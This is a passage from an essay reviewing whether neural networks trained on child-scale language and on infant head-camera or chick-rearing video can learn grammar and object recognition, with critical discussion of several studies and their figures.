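The networks chose the last type most often, and the correct type was their second-rarest choice. The two types that move the main auxiliary and don't delete the wrong one made up 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the transformers', compared with 33% for random choice. The networks' most common choice differs from the correct question only in its first word, so they had apparently learned what a relative clause looks like but not which auxiliary belongs at the front.

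In a second experiment, the networks were trained to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs from the transcripts. They nearly always produced the right first word for ordinary statements. When the two rules gave different answers, the networks followed the word-order rule more often than the hierarchical one. Some networks had first learned to predict the next word on the whole collection, which should have helped them learn the hierarchical rule if other sentences provide indirect evidence for it. This pretraining made the LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and the transformers less hierarchical.

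For some pairs of auxiliaries, the networks followed neither rule and always put the same auxiliary at the front, wherever it stood in the statement. Linguists have rarely considered rules about individual words as alternatives to the hierarchical rule, but a learner without strong biases seems prone to learn them.

Yedetore and colleagues argue that these designs are the best general-purpose learners of text, so they would probably have learned the hierarchical rule if the speech contained clear evidence for it. Mueller and Linzen's result weakens this argument, because their network mostly moved the right auxiliary after pretraining on only 5 million words of speech to children. Their network had a different design, learned by filling in hidden stretches of text, and was trained on many more examples, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered. Still, its success suggests that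 the speech contains more evidence than Yedetore's networks could use.

### Parasitic gaps

Question formation is an old and much-studied example, but some linguists think rarer constructions make a better case. In *I know who you talked with yesterday*, *who* belongs in the empty place after *with*. Linguists call *who* a filler and the empty place a gap. Some parts of a sentence, called islands, don't normally allow gaps. The phrase *after seeing …* is an island, so one can ask *Who did he trust after seeing Jack?* but not *Who did he trust Jack after seeing?*

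Wilcox, Futrell and Levy had found that networks expect gaps after fillers and are surprised by gaps in islands, and concluded that children could learn these facts from what they hear. Lan and colleagues replied with a construction called a parasitic gap, which is a gap that becomes acceptable inside an island because there is another gap outside it:

- *I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon.* (correct)
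- *I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon.* (incorrect)

Both sentences have a gap after *talking to*, inside the subject, which is an island. Only the first also has a gap after *annoy*, which makes the gap inside the subject acceptable. The researchers also tested across-the-board movement, a related pattern in which both halves of a phrase joined by *and* need a gap, as in *I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon*.

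The researchers generated 8,064 sets of sentences with parasitic gaps and 6,624 with across-the-board movement, and compared the probabilities each model gave to *soon* and *you* (or similar words) after *annoy*. Of seven models, GPT-3 did best, getting 40.9% of the parasitic gaps and 71.6% of the across-the-board sentences right. No other model scored above 18.1% on parasitic gaps or 30.1% on across-the-board movement. Guessing would score about 50%, so most of the models preferred the ungrammatical version.

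This could just mean that *you* is much more common than *soon* after *annoy*. The researchers therefore added a more lenient test, which compares the same choice with and without a filler. For example, a network fails the strict test if it gives *soon* a tenth of the probability of *you* after *I know who John's talking to is going to annoy*. But if it gives *soon* only a thirtieth of the probability of *you* after *I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy*, the filler has tripled the odds of a gap and the network passes the lenient test.

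A transformer trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, about as many words as a child hears in eight years, passed the lenient test for only 14.4% of the parasitic gaps. GPT-2, trained on 8 billion tokens, scored below 80% on both constructions. Only GPT-3 and GPT-j, each trained on over 100 billion tokens, scored convincingly high.

Lan and colleagues then tried to find out whether the text or the network caused the failure. They added 200 sentences to the Wikipedia text, half with the missing constructions and half matching sentences with no filler or gap, and trained the transformer again. The added sentences were simpler than the test sentences and had no phrases like *is going to*.

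| Test | Original text | With 200 added sentences |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parasitic gaps, strict | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, lenient | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board, strict | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board, lenient | 56.7% | 97.2% |

The researchers take this as tentative evidence that the original text was too poor. The network did much better when it had examples, so its failure was not entirely due to its design.

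I find the result less persuasive than the size of the gain suggests. The added sentences began with *I know who John* and ended with words like *soon*, as the test sentences did. In a footnote, the researchers mention that a network could pass the lenient test by learning that *who* goes with *soon* and *that* goes with *you*, regardless of where these words appear. The added sentences would teach almost exactly this. The researchers trained only one enriched network, and it still scored 5.3% on the strict test for parasitic gaps. They also accept that the original text might contain other evidence that a better learner could use.

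### PoSH-Bench

Most of these studies tested one construction each, with different texts and methods. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, put four constructions into a single benchmark called PoSH-Bench, with 4,500 minimal pairs made from words that are common both in text for children and in Wikipedia. Besides question formation, it covers these three:

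- Islands: *Who did he trust after seeing Jack?* is correct, and *Who did he trust Jack after seeing?* is not. The benchmark has three types of island.
- Binding: *The boy said the girl likes herself* is correct, and the same sentence with *himself* is not.
- *Wanna*: *When do you wanna laugh?* is correct, and *Who do you wanna laugh?* is not, although one can say *Who do you want to laugh?*

They trained networks on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. In the three smaller sets, about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech, including speech to children, conversations and film subtitles, and the rest was simple writing such as children's stories. They made two versions of each of these three sets, one with the direct evidence and one without it. For the second, they removed every question with a relative clause in its subject (about 0.2% of the sentences) and every sentence where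 a word like *herself* followed at least two nouns or pronouns (about 0.07%). A check of 1,000 remaining candidate questions found none that the filter had missed. There was nothing to remove for islands and *wanna*, because no correct sentence directly shows that another one is forbidden.

The table gives the transformers' scores, averaged over three networks at each size. For comparison, the first column gives the scores of a 5-gram model, which predicts each word only from the four words before it. GPT-2 has the same design as the larger transformers but learned from 40 gigabytes of mostly written text.

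| Construction | 5-gram, 10 million, no direct evidence | 10 million, no direct evidence | 50 million, no direct evidence | 100 million, direct evidence included | GPT-2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Islands | 58.3% | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Question formation | 60.7% | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| Binding | 45.3% | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| *Wanna* | 77.4% | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 43.6% |
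| Average | 60.4% | 63.6% | 69.0% | 74.7% | 73.7% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can extract hierarchical regularities from 10 million words of indirect evidence, because all four scores are significantly above 50%. But the 5-gram model, which cannot represent a rule about phrases, averages 60.4%, only about three points lower, and does better on questions. A score somewhat above 50% on these pairs is therefore not evidence of a hierarchical rule. *When do you wanna laugh?* is only five words long, so a 5-gram spans the whole question and can capture that *when* fits with *laugh* better than *who* does.

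The improvement with more text is better evidence, since the 5-gram model's average didn't rise. For binding, most of the improvement came from pairs like *The boy said the girl likes herself*, where the transformers rose from 61.0% at 10 million words to 91.1% at 100 million. But a network can get these right by matching *herself* to the nearest noun. On the other binding pairs, the transformers rose only from 44.6% to 55.1%. These include sentences in which the nearest noun is misleading, such as *The girl said that the man who likes the woman sees himself*.

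Question formation didn't improve at all. At 100 million words, the transformers got 57.7% of the pairs right when the subject contained a clause like *who did read the book*, and about half when it contained one like *who the boy did see*. Children also find the second kind harder, but they improve with age. In Crain and Nakayama's experiment, the younger children formed 38% of the questions correctly, and the older ones, aged about four and a half to nearly six, formed 80% correctly. In a study of binding, children went from 57.5% correct soon after their fourth birthday to 89.4% soon after their sixth. The children's scores are not directly comparable with the networks', because the children had to produce questions or show what they understood, but the networks seem to learn much more slowly from each additional year's worth of words.

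The kind of training text also mattered. Networks trained on Wikipedia did badly on *wanna*, which hardly ever occurs there, and this may also explain GPT-2's low score. But on questions, the transformers trained on Wikipedia were ahead at every size, with scores of about 60%. Mueller and Linzen found the opposite. Their network was trained to form questions before the test, whereas the PoSH-Bench networks only had to compare finished ones, so the two tests may not measure the same ability.

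### Learning a construction from its relatives

Removing the direct evidence from the text made little difference. At 10 million words, the transformers averaged 63.6% without it and 60.3% with it. At 50 million words, they averaged 69.0% without it and 66.9% with it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the removed questions were unusually complex, so the remaining text was easier to learn from. For question formation, we can learn little about indirect evidence from this result, because the networks scored near 50% even with the direct evidence and so had little to lose when it was removed.

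Other experiments with filtered text show the role of indirect evidence more clearly. In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald studied phrases like *a beautiful five days*, which are rare and unusual because *a* normally goes with a singular noun. They trained transformers on about as much text as a child might encounter, after removing all such phrases. The networks still learned the construction better than altered versions of it, such as ones with a different word order. Further filtering suggested that the networks had generalised from related phrases like *a few days*, which also combine *a* with a plural.

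In the same year, Abhinav Patil and colleagues applied this method to many constructions, including binding and some islands. They removed the sentences that would directly teach a construction, trained LSTMs and transformers on the rest, and tested them with minimal pairs. Both did surprisingly well. The transformers predicted text better than the LSTMs but were no better at these generalisations. The training text was written for adults, so the results don't show that speech to children would have been enough.

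These results fit the argument of Perfors and colleagues that counting only the deciding sentences underestimates the evidence. The size of the underestimate depends on the construction. *A few days* differs from *a beautiful five days* by little more than a choice of words, so generalising from one to the other is a small step. Generalising from statements with relative clauses to questions about them requires a learner to combine two things it has seen separately.

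### Adding a bias to the network

If ordinary networks learn too slowly, researchers can try to build in the missing biases. Yang and colleagues gave a small transformer each of three biases and trained it on 10 million words.

The weakest bias came from training the network to predict strings of brackets before training it on English. In these strings, every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later on. The strings have no words or meaning, but predicting them requires keeping track of which brackets are still open, just as following a long sentence requires keeping track of its subject.

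The strongest bias used trees of the grammatical relations between words. When a transformer processes a word, it gives each earlier word a weight, called attention, that determines how much that earlier word contributes. The researchers trained the network to give more attention to words that are close in the tree, even if they are far apart in the sentence. In *The zebra that is limping is hungry*, this connects *zebra* with *hungry*. The trees came from a parser, a program that works out sentence structure. Such parsers learn from sentences that linguists have labelled, so the network indirectly benefited from labels, which children don't receive.

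The third bias imitates a small child's limited memory. It subtracts a penalty from the attention score of each earlier word, equal to the word's distance from the current word multiplied by rᵗ, where t counts the passes through the text and r was 0.6. For a word ten places back, the penalty is 6 when t is 1, which cuts its weight relative to the current word by a factor of about 400. When t is 10, the penalty is only 0.06 and hardly matters. The network learns from nearby words first and gradually takes in longer stretches. The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 that children benefit from such a limitation because it hides confusing detail.

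On three broad collections of minimal pairs, covering phenomena such as subject-verb agreement, the network with trees did best and the one with the growing memory came second. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were much smaller and less consistent, and none of the biases helped with everything. Trees helped with binding and question formation but not with islands, even though islands also depend on phrase structure. Bracket practice combined with the growing memory helped with islands.

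This is some evidence against the idea that a general preference for hierarchy is all that children need. It is also consistent with Berwick and colleagues' point that a learner can know a language's phrases without using them in its rules. But the researchers tried only one way of implementing each bias, in a small network trained on little text, and another might have worked better.

In 2025, R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths combined the explicit preferences of a Bayesian learner, called a prior, with a neural network's ability to learn from ordinary text. Bayesian learners like that of Perfors and colleagues can't easily handle such text, and nobody can write a prior directly into a network's weights. McCoy and Griffiths therefore drew many artificial languages from a Bayesian prior and adjusted the network's starting weights until it could learn each language from a few examples.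 This transferred, or "distilled", the prior into the network, which could then learn formal patterns from little data, as a Bayesian model can, and could also learn aspects of English syntax from natural sentences.

Only the network's starting weights changed, while its design stayed the same. The method shows how a bias can be present before learning begins without being a separate rule or module, so it is useful for testing proposals about what children have in place before they learn a language. The starting weights came from far more languages than any child encounters, so the experiment can't show whether a child could acquire such a bias from experience.

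### How realistic the experiments are

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared nine studies of this kind, including several from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train good language models on child-sized texts. On BLiMP, a broad collection of minimal pairs, the best network trained on 100 million words scored 86%, close to the roughly 90% that individual adults score. Scores were lower on the constructions that linguists use in the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Across the studies, much of what networks learned came from the first 10 million words, and the next 90 million often helped more with what they could already do than with what they couldn't.

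The researchers did not agree on what counts as a realistic text. Some trained their networks only on speech to children, while others, including one winner of the competition, used none. The choice seemed to matter little, since networks trained on 4.3 million words of transcribed conversations with children and on the same amount of Wikipedia both scored 61% on BLiMP. Bazin and colleagues infer that networks probably learn differently from children, or that children use something in speech that a network can't pick up, such as who is talking. The inference is plausible, but equal scores on a broad test can hide differences on particular constructions, as PoSH-Bench shows for *wanna*.

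Repetition is a more serious problem. Most of the networks went through their text between three and ten times. A network that reads 100 million words ten times has processed a billion, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The competition's organisers replied that people can remember what they heard and learn from it again. Children surely do this to some extent, but they are very unlikely to replay every sentence ten times.

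The transcripts also leave out information that children have, including what the child could see, what the speaker wanted, and intonation, which often marks where phrases begin and end. But the text is already divided into words, while children have to find the words in a stream of sound. These differences work in opposite directions, so we can't say whether the experiments make learning harder or easier overall.

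### Pouring the glass with water

The remaining case depends on the meanings of verbs. English speakers can *load hay into the wagon* or *load the wagon with hay*. They can *pour water into the glass* but not *pour the glass with water*, and they can *fill the glass with water* but not *fill water into the glass*. In 1979, C. L. Baker pointed out that it is puzzling how anyone learns which verbs allow which forms. Children readily extend such patterns to new verbs, adults don't reliably correct them, and no obvious difference separates the verbs that allow both forms from those that don't. Children do make mistakes, such as "I spilled it of orange juice", but they eventually stop.

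Steven Pinker proposed that the difference depends on fine details of meaning. A verb allows both forms only if it describes both how something moves and what state the container or surface ends up in. *Fill* describes only the glass's final state, and *pour* describes only how the water moves. The account also needs finer classes of verbs, since one can *spray the floor with water* but not *drip the floor with water*. Spraying forces the water in a direction, while dripping only lets it fall. On Pinker's account, children learn what the verbs mean, but the rules that connect these meanings to grammar are innate.

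Children might also notice which forms they never hear. Suppose that verbs allowing both forms appear in the *with* form a quarter of the time. If *pour* were such a verb, the chance of hearing it twenty times without hearing the *with* form would be 0.75²⁰, or about 1 in 300. A child could reasonably conclude that *pour* doesn't allow the *with* form. But this doesn't work for rare verbs. Pinker's example is *ladle*, which also sounds wrong in *I ladled the floor with paint*. Someone who has heard *ladle* once has almost no evidence from the missing form, so they must be relying on the verb's similarity to other verbs.

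Veres and Sampson (2023), in *Self supervised learning and the poverty of the stimulus*, tested whether language models learn these facts. They used 137 sentences, about half of them ungrammatical, with verbs that allow only one form. Most of their models had been fine-tuned on CoLA, a collection of sentences that people had labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. They scored each model by the correlation between its judgements and the right answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. A model that accepts everything scores 0, even though it is right about every good sentence. With verbs like *pour*, an early model, BERT, accepted 90% of the good sentences and 86% of the bad ones, and scored 0.05.

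The table shows results from a later comparison that adds a group of verbs that apply to solid things, as in *attach shelves to the wall*. With these verbs, the wrong form (*attach the wall with shelves*) sounds especially bad.

| Model | Verbs like *pour* | Verbs like *fill* | Verbs like *attach* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, large, fine-tuned | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| ELECTRA, base, fine-tuned | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
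| ELECTRA, large, fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3, no fine-tuning on CoLA | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

The large ELECTRA model scored higher than people on the first two groups, while GPT-3, which is about 500 times larger, accepted nearly every sentence. Veres and Sampson argue that the labels explain the difference. CoLA contains the sentence *Carla poured the pitcher with lemonade*, marked as unacceptable, and the same sentence was in the test. Such a label is direct negative evidence, which children hardly ever get. They conclude that text without labels is not enough to learn these facts, and that a fine-tuned model may succeed through shortcuts.

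BERT's representations contain a likely shortcut. Verbs like *pour* and *dribble* were close to *spray* and *sprinkle*, apparently because all of them go with liquids. A learner that groups verbs by what they act on will wrongly allow *pour* to behave like *spray*. People did not seem to use this grouping. The few volunteers tested on verbs like *attach* made no errors, while the models mostly did no better on those verbs than on the others.

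The claim about labels goes beyond the evidence. BERT was trained on the same labels as ELECTRA and still did poorly, so the labels were not sufficient. ELECTRA's pretraining was also unusual, because it was trained to detect words in ordinary text that another network had replaced with plausible alternatives. This provided a kind of negative evidence without human labels, which may have helped. A fair test of the labels would compare the same model with and without them.

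The researchers also tested GPT-3 differently, by asking it whether each sentence was grammatical instead of comparing the probabilities of the two forms. A model can assign one form a higher probability and still be unable to report the difference when asked. In March 2023, ChatGPT labelled *Amy poured the glass with water* correct but added that *Amy poured water into the glass* would be more natural, which suggests it had learned something about the difference. Both GPT-3 versions in the study had also been trained to follow instructions, so neither had learned only from unlabelled text.

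Current models are far better at judging grammar. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which sentence of each PoSH-Bench pair was grammatical, it was right for 91.6% of the *wanna* pairs and between 93.6% and 100% in the other eight groups, including all three kinds of question. But choosing between two sentences is easier than judging one at a time, and PoSH-Bench has no verbs of the *pour* type. Even a perfect score on Baker's verbs would now be hard to interpret, because current models are trained with a great deal of human feedback, and their training text probably includes linguistics papers that mark *pour the glass with water* as wrong with an asterisk.

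## Networks trained on what infants and newly hatched chicks see

The transcripts in the language experiments leave out everything the child could see. Internet photographs are a poor substitute because people chose and framed them. A child at home sees the same few rooms over and over, often blurred by the child's movement or partly blocked, and may never see a zebra. Researchers have attached small cameras to children's heads and trained networks on the recordings to find out what a network can learn from such a view.

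### Recordings from a child's head

The best-known collection, SAYCam, comes from three children, S, A and Y, who each wore a camera for an hour or two a week from about six months of age to two and a half years. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) puts the total at 478 hours and notes that most of the speech is caregivers' simple instructions and descriptions. BabyView, a newer collection, has about 860 hours from more than 30 children. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that BabyView's camera records clearer sound and has a taller field of view, so it more often captures what someone is talking about.

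A head camera doesn't follow the eyes, but *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites eye-tracking studies in which 80% of children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the camera's picture. The amount of footage is a bigger limitation, since all of BabyView adds up to only about three months of waking life.

A child's view also has advantages. Tsutsui and Crandall (2021), in *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, recorded children and their parents playing with 24 toys. The children's views of the toys were more varied than the parents', and imitating this variety helped train classifiers that generalised better, even to pictures not taken with a head camera.

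### What one child's view can teach

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained generic networks on SAYCam without labels and got their best results with DINO, the self-distillation method. They froze each network and tested its representation on nine tasks. In seven of these the network classified pictures, including ImageNet photographs and images of different kinds of places and of things in child S's surroundings, and in the other two it outlined objects. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the score of the same kind of network trained on all of ImageNet.

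| Training data | Relative score |
|---|---:|
| All of ImageNet | 100 |
| 10% of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7 |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5 |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5 |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2 |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6 |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5 |
| None (random weights) | 18.6 |

The standard errors are mostly six to eight points, so the small differences between rows mean little. But the networks clearly learned a lot from a few weeks of what one child saw. In the representation learned without labels from child S, the 1,000 ImageNet categories fell into rough groups such as dogs, birds, vehicles and clothing.

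The classifiers on top of the frozen networks learned from large labelled collections, so these scores don't measure label efficiency. An earlier paper, *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), did report that networks trained on SAYCam could support generalisation from a few training examples of a category to new ones.

The networks trained on children's video from SAYCam were worse at separating an object from its background than the network trained on all of ImageNet. This showed in one of the nine tests, where a classifier learns to recognise 50 everyday objects against six backgrounds and then has to recognise them against five others. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had a similar weakness, so Orhan and Lake suggest that a network may have to be trained on objects against many backgrounds before it learns to ignore the background. If so, a child's home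 is a bad place to learn the difference between the stripes rule and the grass rule, because an object there, such as the crib, is usually seen against the same background.

### Extrapolating to a whole childhood

All of SAYCam amounts to about 40 days of waking life. Adding the other two children's footage to child S's raised the score in the table by only half a point, which suggests that even a few years of such video may not close the gap with ImageNet. *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (Orhan, 2021) had estimated that networks would need between a million and a billion years of natural visual experience to recognise objects as well as people do.

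Two years later, Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, reduced the estimate to a few years. The earlier one had increased only the amount of video. This time Orhan also varied the size of the network and the sharpness of the pictures, trained 78 networks by masked reconstruction, and fitted their accuracy with the formula

accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃)

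where n is the amount of video, d is the number of weights in the network and r is the number of pixels in each picture. The factors multiply, so extra video is worth more to a large network with sharp pictures than to a small one with coarse pictures.

The largest network learned from about 5,000 hours of video. After fine-tuning with 13 labelled photographs per ImageNet category, its top five guesses included the right category 59.8% of the time. With about 26 per category, the figure was 71.4%. If the amount of video, the size of the network and the number of pixels all increased fourfold, the formula predicts 83.5% with the smaller set of labels and 93.6% with the larger, which is above the 90% Orhan took as the human level. This would require 20,000 hours of video. Orhan gives this as 2.3 years, which assumes no sleep, but a child who is awake for 12 hours a day would need about four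 and a half years.

For silhouettes, noisy pictures and other altered photographs, a 25-fold increase raises the predicted accuracy to only 70.6%, slightly below the 72.3% that people achieve. That would require 14.2 years of continuous video, equivalent to about 28 years of waking life, which is longer than a childhood.

I would not put much weight on either prediction. When Orhan kept the network small and the pictures coarse, the new data still implied between one million and 100 million years, so the optimistic result depends heavily on how the three factors combine outside the tested range. The formula would also eventually predict accuracies above 100%. And despite the comparison with human experience, only a tenth of the video came from SAYCam, while about 77% came from adults' head cameras and another 13% from films.

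Pretraining on raw video still gave much lower scores than pretraining on curated photographs. Orhan's largest network, pretrained on more than 17 million video frames, reached 59.8%. The contrastive predictive coding network of 2020, pretrained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, reached 78.3% on the same measure with about the same number of labels. Part of this difference may come from Orhan's training method, masked reconstruction, which does especially badly when labels are scarce.

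### Motion, depth and the edges of objects

Recognising 1,000 categories of photograph may be the wrong thing to expect of a baby. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used BabyView to train a network for abilities that infants develop much earlier, such as following motion, judging depth and telling where one object ends and another begins.

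The network sees two frames of video less than half a second apart. It gets the whole of the first frame but only a tenth of the second, and has to predict the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few visible patches of the second are useful mainly because they reveal what has moved. After training, one can find an object by changing the input:

1. Show the network a single frame.
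2. Take a small patch on a cup, say, and place it slightly to one side in the second frame.
3. Let the network predict the rest of the second frame.
4. Compare this with its prediction when the patch stays where it was. Whatever moved along with the patch belongs to the same object.

This method requires no labels at any stage. On a test of outlining objects, the network rivalled some systems trained on a large collection of human-drawn outlines, though a stronger one beat it. It correctly judged which of two points was further away more than 90% of the time. A network trained on 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most tasks, even when it saw the video only once and in roughly the order the child experienced it.

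This is impressive evidence of total data efficiency as well as label efficiency, because the network learned from much less than a child sees. The result depended heavily on the training design, and performance fell substantially when the researchers trained on the same video but hid equal shares of both frames. They also wrote the procedure for reading out each ability, such as the four steps above, and a child would have to get something equivalent from evolution or learning. The network processes only two frames at a time, so researchers can't use it to tell whether it represents a hidden object as still existing. It also doesn't learn the names of things.

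### Sixty-one hours of words and pictures

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tried to teach a network the names of things from the recordings of child S. They used 61 hours of recordings with speech, made when the child was 6 to 25 months old and covering about 1% of the child's waking life in that period. This gave them 37,500 transcribed utterances paired with 600,000 video frames.

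The vision part of the network first learned from the child's video, without words. Contrastive training then matched each utterance with the frames recorded at the same moment. If the child often hears "ball" with a ball in view, the network should learn to represent the word and pictures of balls similarly.

In the test, the network got a word and had to choose the matching picture from four, so guessing would score 25%. The first version used frames from child S's recordings and covered 22 words. The second used pictures of single objects on a white background and covered 64 words.

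| Network | Child's own surroundings | Objects on white |
|---|---:|---:|
| Words paired with the wrong frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Untrained vision | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| Child S's words and video | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CLIP, 400 million captioned web pictures | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Linear probe with thousands of labels | 81.6% | 90.7% |

The result in the first column is far above chance, but only when the words are matched with the right frames, so the network did learn from the pairing. It learned less from each utterance than it would have from a label. A linear probe trained on the same vision network with 1% of the labels scored 65.9%, and Vong and colleagues estimate that one directly labelled picture is worth at least seven natural examples.

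One objection is that the first test is too easy. The pictures come from the same surroundings as the training data, so the network could pass by recognising one particular crib in one particular room. The near tie with CLIP is also less impressive than it looks. CLIP gets almost everything right on clean pictures, so its 66.7% suggests that many of the frames are blurred or show several of the named things at once. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 15 categories that didn't overlap. The second test measures what we normally mean by knowing a word, and the network did much worse on it. Anna Mao, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, also notes that the network struggled in unfamiliar scenes, and thinks association may be a solid start but not enough to learn a word fully.

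We can estimate how many words the network learned by assuming that it always identifies those words correctly and is right one time in four by chance on the others. By this estimate, it learned about 49% of the words in the child's own surroundings and about 13% of those in the second test. Some of its errors came from misleading associations. For example, it associated "hand" with sand because Child S mostly heard the word while playing with sand. A parent can correct this mistake by holding up a hand, but the network cannot detect what a speaker is pointing at.

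### When the speech doesn't match the view

The method depends on people talking about what the child can see, which they do only a small part of the time. Tan and colleagues measured this in BabyView by using CLIP to score how well each utterance matched the frames recorded with it. On average, 12.64% of utterances matched closely, and the share was twice as high in some families as in others. A typical match was "There's your green chair". Many of the rest were about absent things, like the cows the child would see in Ohio, or were meant for another adult. The true share may be somewhat higher, because people could match some utterances to frames that CLIP scored as unrelated.

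*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects learning by training the same kinds of network on four collections with roughly similar numbers of pictures and utterances. The tests used words from each network's own training text and covered nouns, adjectives and sentences whose grammar affects which picture fits. Guessing scores 50%. The table shows the results for a contrastive network. The match column compares real pairs of words and pictures with random pairs; 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum.

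| Training data | Match | Words | Grammar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Children's head cameras (BabyView) | 0.012 | 53.4% | 53.8% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.2% | 51.5% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 60.6% | 51.6% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 68.8% | 64.1% |

A network that learned by generating captions did even worse on BabyView, scoring 50.5% overall. Training on pictures and speech together also didn't improve the contrastive network's score on text-only tests, which went from 72.4% to 71.4%.

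This result is compatible with that of Vong and colleagues, though the two seem at first to conflict. By the same rough calculation, a score of 53.4% with two choices means that the network had learned about 7% of the words, which is not far from the 13% for objects on a white background. Both networks learned little that carried over to new pictures, and the high score came from testing in familiar surroundings.

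Lin and colleagues blame the weak match between what is said and what is in view, with some experimental support. When they shuffled a growing share of the captions on the photographs, the contrastive network's overall score fell from 66.5% to chance. But with three quarters of the captions shuffled, it still scored 61.2%, well above the 53.6% from BabyView. So a network can learn a fair amount from good pictures with descriptive captions, even when only a quarter of the captions are on the right picture. The blur, repeated scenes and short utterances in BabyView are probably part of the problem too.

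Children learn from this kind of input, and Lin and colleagues list several abilities that might help them, such as following a speaker's gaze or pointing finger and connecting a word with something that happened a minute ago. The networks in these experiments pair each utterance only with frames from the same moment.

### Chicks that have seen one object

In controlled rearing, researchers control everything an animal sees from birth, which nobody can do with a child. They usually use newly hatched chicks because chicks can walk on their first day and need no parent. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* points out that young monkeys, rats and pigeons need a caregiver, and that seeing the caregiver would already teach them something about objects.

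*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and put each one alone in a box with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object in the box was a computer-generated shape that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first thing they see, and Wood used this to test whether they recognized the object. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object, often from a new angle, and the other showed a different object. Wood counted a chick as correct if it spent more time with the familiar one.

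The chicks recognised their object from all 11 new ranges of angles. They succeeded even when the other object matched what they had seen before more closely, pixel by pixel, than the new view did.

Pandey and colleagues then rebuilt the boxes in a video game engine, moved a virtual animal around in them and recorded what it would see. They trained convolutional networks on these images without labels, then froze the networks and added a linear probe to tell the two objects apart. Accuracy on new viewing angles ranged from 68.5% to 82.6%, depending on the training method, compared with 50% for guessing.

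Some of this success came from the architecture. An untrained 34-layer network scored 76.1%, and one of the training methods raised this by only 4.2 points, though it raised a 10-layer network's score from 60.1% to 88.9%. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) had already used vision transformers to test whether networks could manage without a convolutional network's built-in bias. These learned by giving similar representations to frames up to a fifth of a second apart. They too did about as well as the chicks or better, although the smallest scored lower than the rest.

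### Are networks hungrier for data than brains?

The chicks and the transformers see numbers of pictures in the same range, if repeats are counted. The usual criticism, that networks need thousands or millions of pictures where an animal needs one object, compares pictures with objects. Pandey, Wood and Wood estimate that a brain takes in a new picture about every tenth of a second, so an animal that sleeps half the time sees 430,000 on its first day. In a week, a chick would see about three million pictures of its one object and the box. The transformers went through 80,000 pictures 100 times, for a total of eight million presentations.

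Labels make the comparison less favourable to the networks. In the main test, the linear probe learned from 11,000 labelled pictures, which showed both objects from every range of angles except the one being tested. The chicks had seen one object from one range of angles, without labels. In a harder version, the probe learned from a single range of angles. The transformers still did about as well as the chicks, but the probe again had 11,000 labelled pictures, including pictures of the second object. The researchers also tried a version without labels, which did better than chance.

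The experiments therefore refute the claim that a network must see many different objects before it can recognise one from a new angle. They provide much less evidence about harder problems, because telling two objects apart in an empty box is so easy that an untrained network gets three quarters of the way. A chick doesn't have to sort a thousand categories or learn what "tractor" means, and networks trained on video of what children see have so far learned to do these things only poorly.

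Networks that learned from the order of the frames did well and badly on roughly the same viewing angles as the chicks, which is better evidence of similar learning than a matching average score. Chicks have other weaknesses that would make good tests for networks. They learn a distorted version of an object that moves too fast, and *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that they recognise objects with solid surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

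## How much more data machines need than people, and why

In the chick experiments, the animals and the networks saw similar numbers of pictures. With language, machines get far more data than people, and this gap is often used to argue that machines learn in some fundamentally worse way.

### Counting the words

Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years contain about 105,000 waking hours, at 16 a day, so the total by adulthood is roughly 200 million words. Training a frontier model takes tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. (A token is a little shorter than a word, which hardly matters at this scale.)

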